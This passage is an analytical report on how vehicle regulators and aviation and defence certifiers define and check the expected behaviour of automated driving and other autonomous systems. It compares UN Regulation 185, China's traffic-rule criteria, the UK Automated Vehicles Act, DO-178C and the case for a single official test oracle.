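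## What do regulators and certifiers accept today?

The authorities that decide whether to accept a safety case differ in how much of the expected behaviour they specify themselves. UN Regulation No. 157 specifies a lot, because it includes its two driver models in an annex. The newer UN rules for more capable cars leave manufacturers to work out how to show that their cars drive well enough.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving

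On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum in which governments agree technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving that share most of their technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a broader group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and that they recognise one another's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template, and each government decides whether and how to use it.

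Regulation 185 has not yet been legally adopted. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement objected.

Both texts apply to systems that can do all of the driving in stated conditions, even if a person must take over when the conditions change. Their basic requirement is that the system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told delegates in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The meeting report is in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs.

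### What the car has to do

The draft global regulation described the expected behaviour in general terms. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's analysis, quotes a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, try to reduce the severity of any crash it cannot avoid and, according to Inside Global Tech, comply with traffic laws. Sidley notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The last amendments to Regulation 185 mostly concerned numbering, wording and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so they are unlikely to have changed this.

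The word "cause" makes the requirement on collisions harder to test, because an oracle that only looked for collisions would fail a car that was hit from behind while waiting at a red light. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a proposed explanation from SAE, an engineers' association, under which manufacturers would analyse the root cause of any collision during testing. If the automated system had played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would remove collisions from the examples of failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or are not caused by the automated car.

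This is a fairer way to judge the car, but the verdict depends heavily on who analyses the crash. Suppose a child runs out from between parked vehicles. One analyst might call the crash unavoidable because the child appeared half a second before impact, while another might conclude from the same trace that the car was going too fast for a street where children could be hidden.

The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. Almost any manoeuvre makes somebody else adjust their speed, so a British proposal explains that joining a motorway, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across traffic are acceptable. An oracle would also need a number for how long a car may wait for a gap before the queue behind it becomes unreasonable, and these examples don't provide one.

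An oracle's verdict can depend as much on definitions as on numbers. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts pointed out that an annex already lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts put off the decision. If an oracle applied the requirements for road users to every animal, nearly every car driven on a summer evening would fail because it would hit insects.

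### What counts as evidence

A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road. The manufacturer tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and uses the results in a safety case. The authority reviews the case and can run its own confirmatory tests. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report safety problems. According to UN News (2026), each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data, which should give investigators a trace to judge.

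Under guidance proposed by the European Commission, assessors would choose scenarios for the authority's tests after considering the system's design and the claims in its safety case. They could test inside, at the edge of or beyond the system's permitted conditions, and could use simulation. The Commission also proposed that manufacturers assess how well their own tests cover surroundings, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road, and warned that no single kind of coverage is enough.

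Monitoring cars in service requires automated oracles, even if approval tests do not. Manufacturers must report failures to meet the behavioural requirements, among other occurrences. Nobody can watch every journey of 100,000 cars the way a test team can watch every run on a track, so software has to pick out possible failures.

GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the European Commission has tested some simple measures that might help separate crashes from normal driving. The Commission used American recordings of human drivers that contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed, scored 0.832. Guessing would score 0.5,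 and a perfect measure would score 1.

That is good for such a simple measure but poor for an oracle used alone. One threshold consistent with the score would catch 80% of crashes but also flag 20% of normal driving, or 20,000 false alarms in 100,000 uneventful journeys. The measures are probably more useful for showing whether a fleet is getting riskier than for judging a single journey.

The regulation's text may also need revision. In September 2026, British officials circulated a list of mismatches between the requirements in Regulation 185 and the assessments authorities must carry out under it. Some requirements have no matching assessment, and vice versa. The officials asked whether to align the assessment provisions with the requirements, simplify them or remove them.

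Japan has raised a different problem with "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Engineers can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and may be unable to reproduce that decision. This could make it very hard to complete the root-cause analysis that SAE's proposal relies on. Japan wants the UN group to consider whether these systems need separate requirements.

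### Who is the competent and careful driver?

Britain proposed an explanation of this phrase in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026), and a longer version followed in July. According to the document's summary, it describes the human driver as a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator", meaning the same comparison applies whatever sensors or software a car uses. Manufacturers would have to explain how they had interpreted the concept and allowed for national differences. They could use a reference driver model, an approach based on behaviours, or several methods together, and no single approach would be presumed better. If they used data on a population of drivers, they would have to select and interpret it appropriately.

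This freedom can change whether a crash counts as a failure. In the earlier example of a car cutting in, a crash at a gap of 13 metres counted as unpreventable under Regulation 157's reaction-time model, but not if the model driver braked half a second sooner. If two manufacturers' cars both crashed at that gap, the manufacturer that had chosen the slower-reacting model driver could excuse the crash. The other would have to count it as a failure, and would have a worse record because it had chosen a stricter standard.

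An authority could object to the slower driver when it reviews the safety case, but it would have no official figure to cite, and the proposed guidance would give it little help in choosing one. Regulation 157, by contrast, prints its models, so anyone can check a verdict against them. However, Olleja and colleagues found that one of these models reacts later than ordinary people do in real near-crashes.

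The guidance is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date. The guidance would explain the rules without adding obligations.

Two American groups read the standard in the draft regulation differently, but both wanted requirements that can be checked. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, was concerned about the comparison with a competent and careful driver and wanted requirements that somebody can assess and verify. Consumer Reports (2026) argued that a system that takes over the driver's role should be evaluated as a driver and held to demonstrable, enforceable standards. Their reasons probably differed, because a vague standard lets a manufacturer argue that almost any car meets it but also lets an authority or a court decide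 later that the car did not.

The United States is unlikely to copy the global regulation into law. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The country's road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is instead updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases, driving skills and compliance with the laws of different jurisdictions. It is taking comments until July 2027.

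### Governments that specify more, or plan to

The EU had its own rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN texts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for assessing how a vehicle handles them. This gives manufacturers a more specific target than a general comparison with a human, but a list of parameters can leave things out. The European Transport Safety Council criticized draft rules for requiring vehicles to anticipate danger without explicitly including anticipation in the test parameters. Under those rules, a car could pass by braking hard at the last moment every time.

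China has gone further in testing whether automated cars obey traffic law. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes 398 criteria that researchers at an institute under China's Ministry of Public Security developed for this purpose. The criteria cover 12 core driving tasks, and testers apply them in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. By September 2025, China was using the results in a pilot project for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

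This comes close to an official normative oracle, although it is not presented as one. The number of criteria indicates how much they cover, but not how often their verdicts are correct. Harper and colleagues' estimate of five to ten checks per rule suggests that even 398 criteria may be too few for a complete traffic code. China is also preparing a national regulation based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

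Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail for later. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can drive itself "safely and legally". Under the Act, driving legally means an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car can break a rule occasionally and still qualify. To use an oracle that counts violations, somebody will have to decide what rate is acceptable and whether drifting over a solid line for a second counts as much as running a red light.

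Officials must consider a statement of safety principles when they decide whether a car is safe enough. The Act requires ministers to prepare this statement after consultation. The principles must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer with the cars than without them. In June 2025, the government called for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

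The two aims need different evidence, and a reference driver model can help with only the first. If automated cars had 10% fewer crashes per mile than the drivers they replace, but were so convenient that people travelled 20% further in them, total crashes would rise by 8%. No oracle that scores one journey at a time could detect this rise, and every trace might look excellent.

### US defence

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook is advice for test teams, not a directive. It recommends several things IDA wanted in 2016, including structured safety arguments (which it calls assurance cases), comparison with human performance standards, and task-by-task certification. The assurance case has to explain why meeting the human standards justifies a certificate for the task.

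The Department describes the requirements that testers have to work with as often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. It also says that removing the human operator moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A tester who sets the minimum distance between a drone and a building is therefore making a decision that a pilot used to make, and that decision applies to every future flight.

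The guidebook devotes separate sections to 29 methods and practices, from adversarial testing to instruments that record a system's reasoning. None of these sections has the word "oracle" in its title or is specifically about checking that a test's verdicts are right. Some of the methods would help with that. Model validation, for example, could show whether a simulator measures distances correctly, but not whether the required distance was the right one.

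The binding policy on weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023), is broader. It requires realistic testing to show that an autonomous weapon works as anticipated against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. An oracle for the time and area requirement is simple to write if the commander specifies both beforehand. An oracle for whether the weapon works "as anticipated" is much harder to write, because an adaptive enemy will look for situations that nobody anticipated.

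### Aviation

Civil aviation has the strictest rules on where expected results come from. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers write detailed requirements, derive their tests from them, and must trace each test's expected result back to a requirement. They also measure which code the tests run, to find code that no requirement explains. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must confirm that the tests and their results are correct.

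DO-178C also requires developers to qualify a software tool if it replaces a check that a person would otherwise make and nobody verifies its output. An automated oracle that compares flight-control outputs with expected values and reports "pass" would normally need to be qualified. Developers must show that the tool meets its own requirements, but they don't have to measure its catch rate. Qualification doesn't show that the requirements are right, so a tool whose requirements specify the wrong altitude could still qualify.

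This system works well when engineers can write precise requirements. They can specify how quickly an autopilot should return to its selected altitude, but they cannot write a rule for every arrangement of pixels that shows a runway. Developers may instead train a neural network on labelled images, but then they have no detailed requirements from which to derive the code.

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, set requirements for the training data, and test the trained model on data not used in training. Developers judge the model's output against the labels on the test images, so a mislabelled runway can make a correct detection look like an error. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

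### Does anyone require a validated oracle?

| Regime | Expected behaviour | Who makes it measurable |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions | Regulators, with two driver models as guidance |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | The manufacturer, subject to review |
| China's pilot | Compliance with traffic rules | A government institute, with 398 criteria |
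| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Safe and legal driving | Officials, guided by safety principles |
| US defence guidebook | Mission requirements and human performance standards | Each project's engineers and testers |
| DO-178C | The software's written requirements | The developer, with independent checks for critical software |

Aviation comes closest to requiring a separately validated oracle, because of its rule on tools. None of the road-vehicle provisions discussed here requires a manufacturer to report its oracle's catch rate or false-alarm rate. The new UN rules do seem to permit such evidence. A manufacturer could include it in the safety case, and an authority that doubted the oracle's verdicts could ask for it.

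The UN rules require test environments, including simulators, to be credible. This requirement is valuable because it should expose measurement errors, such as a simulated car stopping more quickly than a real one, but it does not test the standard used to judge the results. Even with a perfectly accurate simulation, a badly written oracle could classify passing a cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare as acceptable.

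### Should there be one official oracle?

A regulator could go further than any of these regimes and issue a single oracle that every manufacturer had to use. The most obvious benefit would be that manufacturers' results could be compared. The safe-distance formulas and guidelines discussed earlier required anything from 7 to 43 metres at the same speed, so two companies could both report that their cars kept a safe distance 99% of the time while using very different definitions of "safe". With a shared oracle, an authority could rank the cars and see whether the whole industry was improving.

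It would also stop manufacturers from choosing the comparator for their own cars. A manufacturer free to choose could try five driver models and report the one that made its car look best. Mutual recognition makes this more serious under Regulation 185, because a manufacturer needs only one authority to accept its choice to sell the car in other participating countries. If one authority is easier to persuade than the rest, manufacturers have a reason to apply there.

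The main argument against an official oracle is that developers would tune their cars to it. Volkswagen, for example, installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A regulator could limit tuning by publishing the rules but keeping the test scenarios secret. The proposed UN guidance might have a similar effect because it lets assessors choose confirmatory tests.

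Local differences in traffic law complicate a worldwide oracle but don't rule it out. For example, a car that leaves 1.2 metres when passing a cyclist in town obeys the law in France, where the minimum is 1 metre, but breaks it in Germany, where the minimum is 1.5 metres. An official oracle could have a common core for collisions and a separate module for each country's law. ETSC considers an audit of compliance with another country's traffic rules insufficient without tests on that country's roads.

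The most interesting objection to an official oracle is that every manufacturer would share its errors. Suppose ten manufacturers write their own oracles, and each oracle has a 10% chance of missing a particular hazard, such as a child on a scooter. On average, one of the ten manufacturers will miss it. If they all use an official oracle with the same 10% chance, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten will miss the hazard. With separate oracles whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion.

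Separate oracles also make errors easier to notice, because an authority can investigate when nine of them flag a trace and the tenth passes it. But there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will miss the hazard, and each company has to find and correct its own mistake, whereas an official oracle needs only one correction. The case for separate oracles is therefore strongest if somebody compares them, which an authority that reviews one safety case at a time may never do.

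A compromise would be to standardise how oracles are tested instead of the oracles themselves. An authority could keep a confidential collection of traces, labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, and require every manufacturer's oracle to catch a minimum share of the unacceptable ones without too many false alarms. Companies could still use different methods, and the authority would have comparable evidence of how far to trust each oracle. It would have to replace the traces regularly so that nobody could tune an oracle to them. It would also need carmakers, safety groups and the police to agree on the labels, and the reactions to "competent and careful" suggest that this would take a while.
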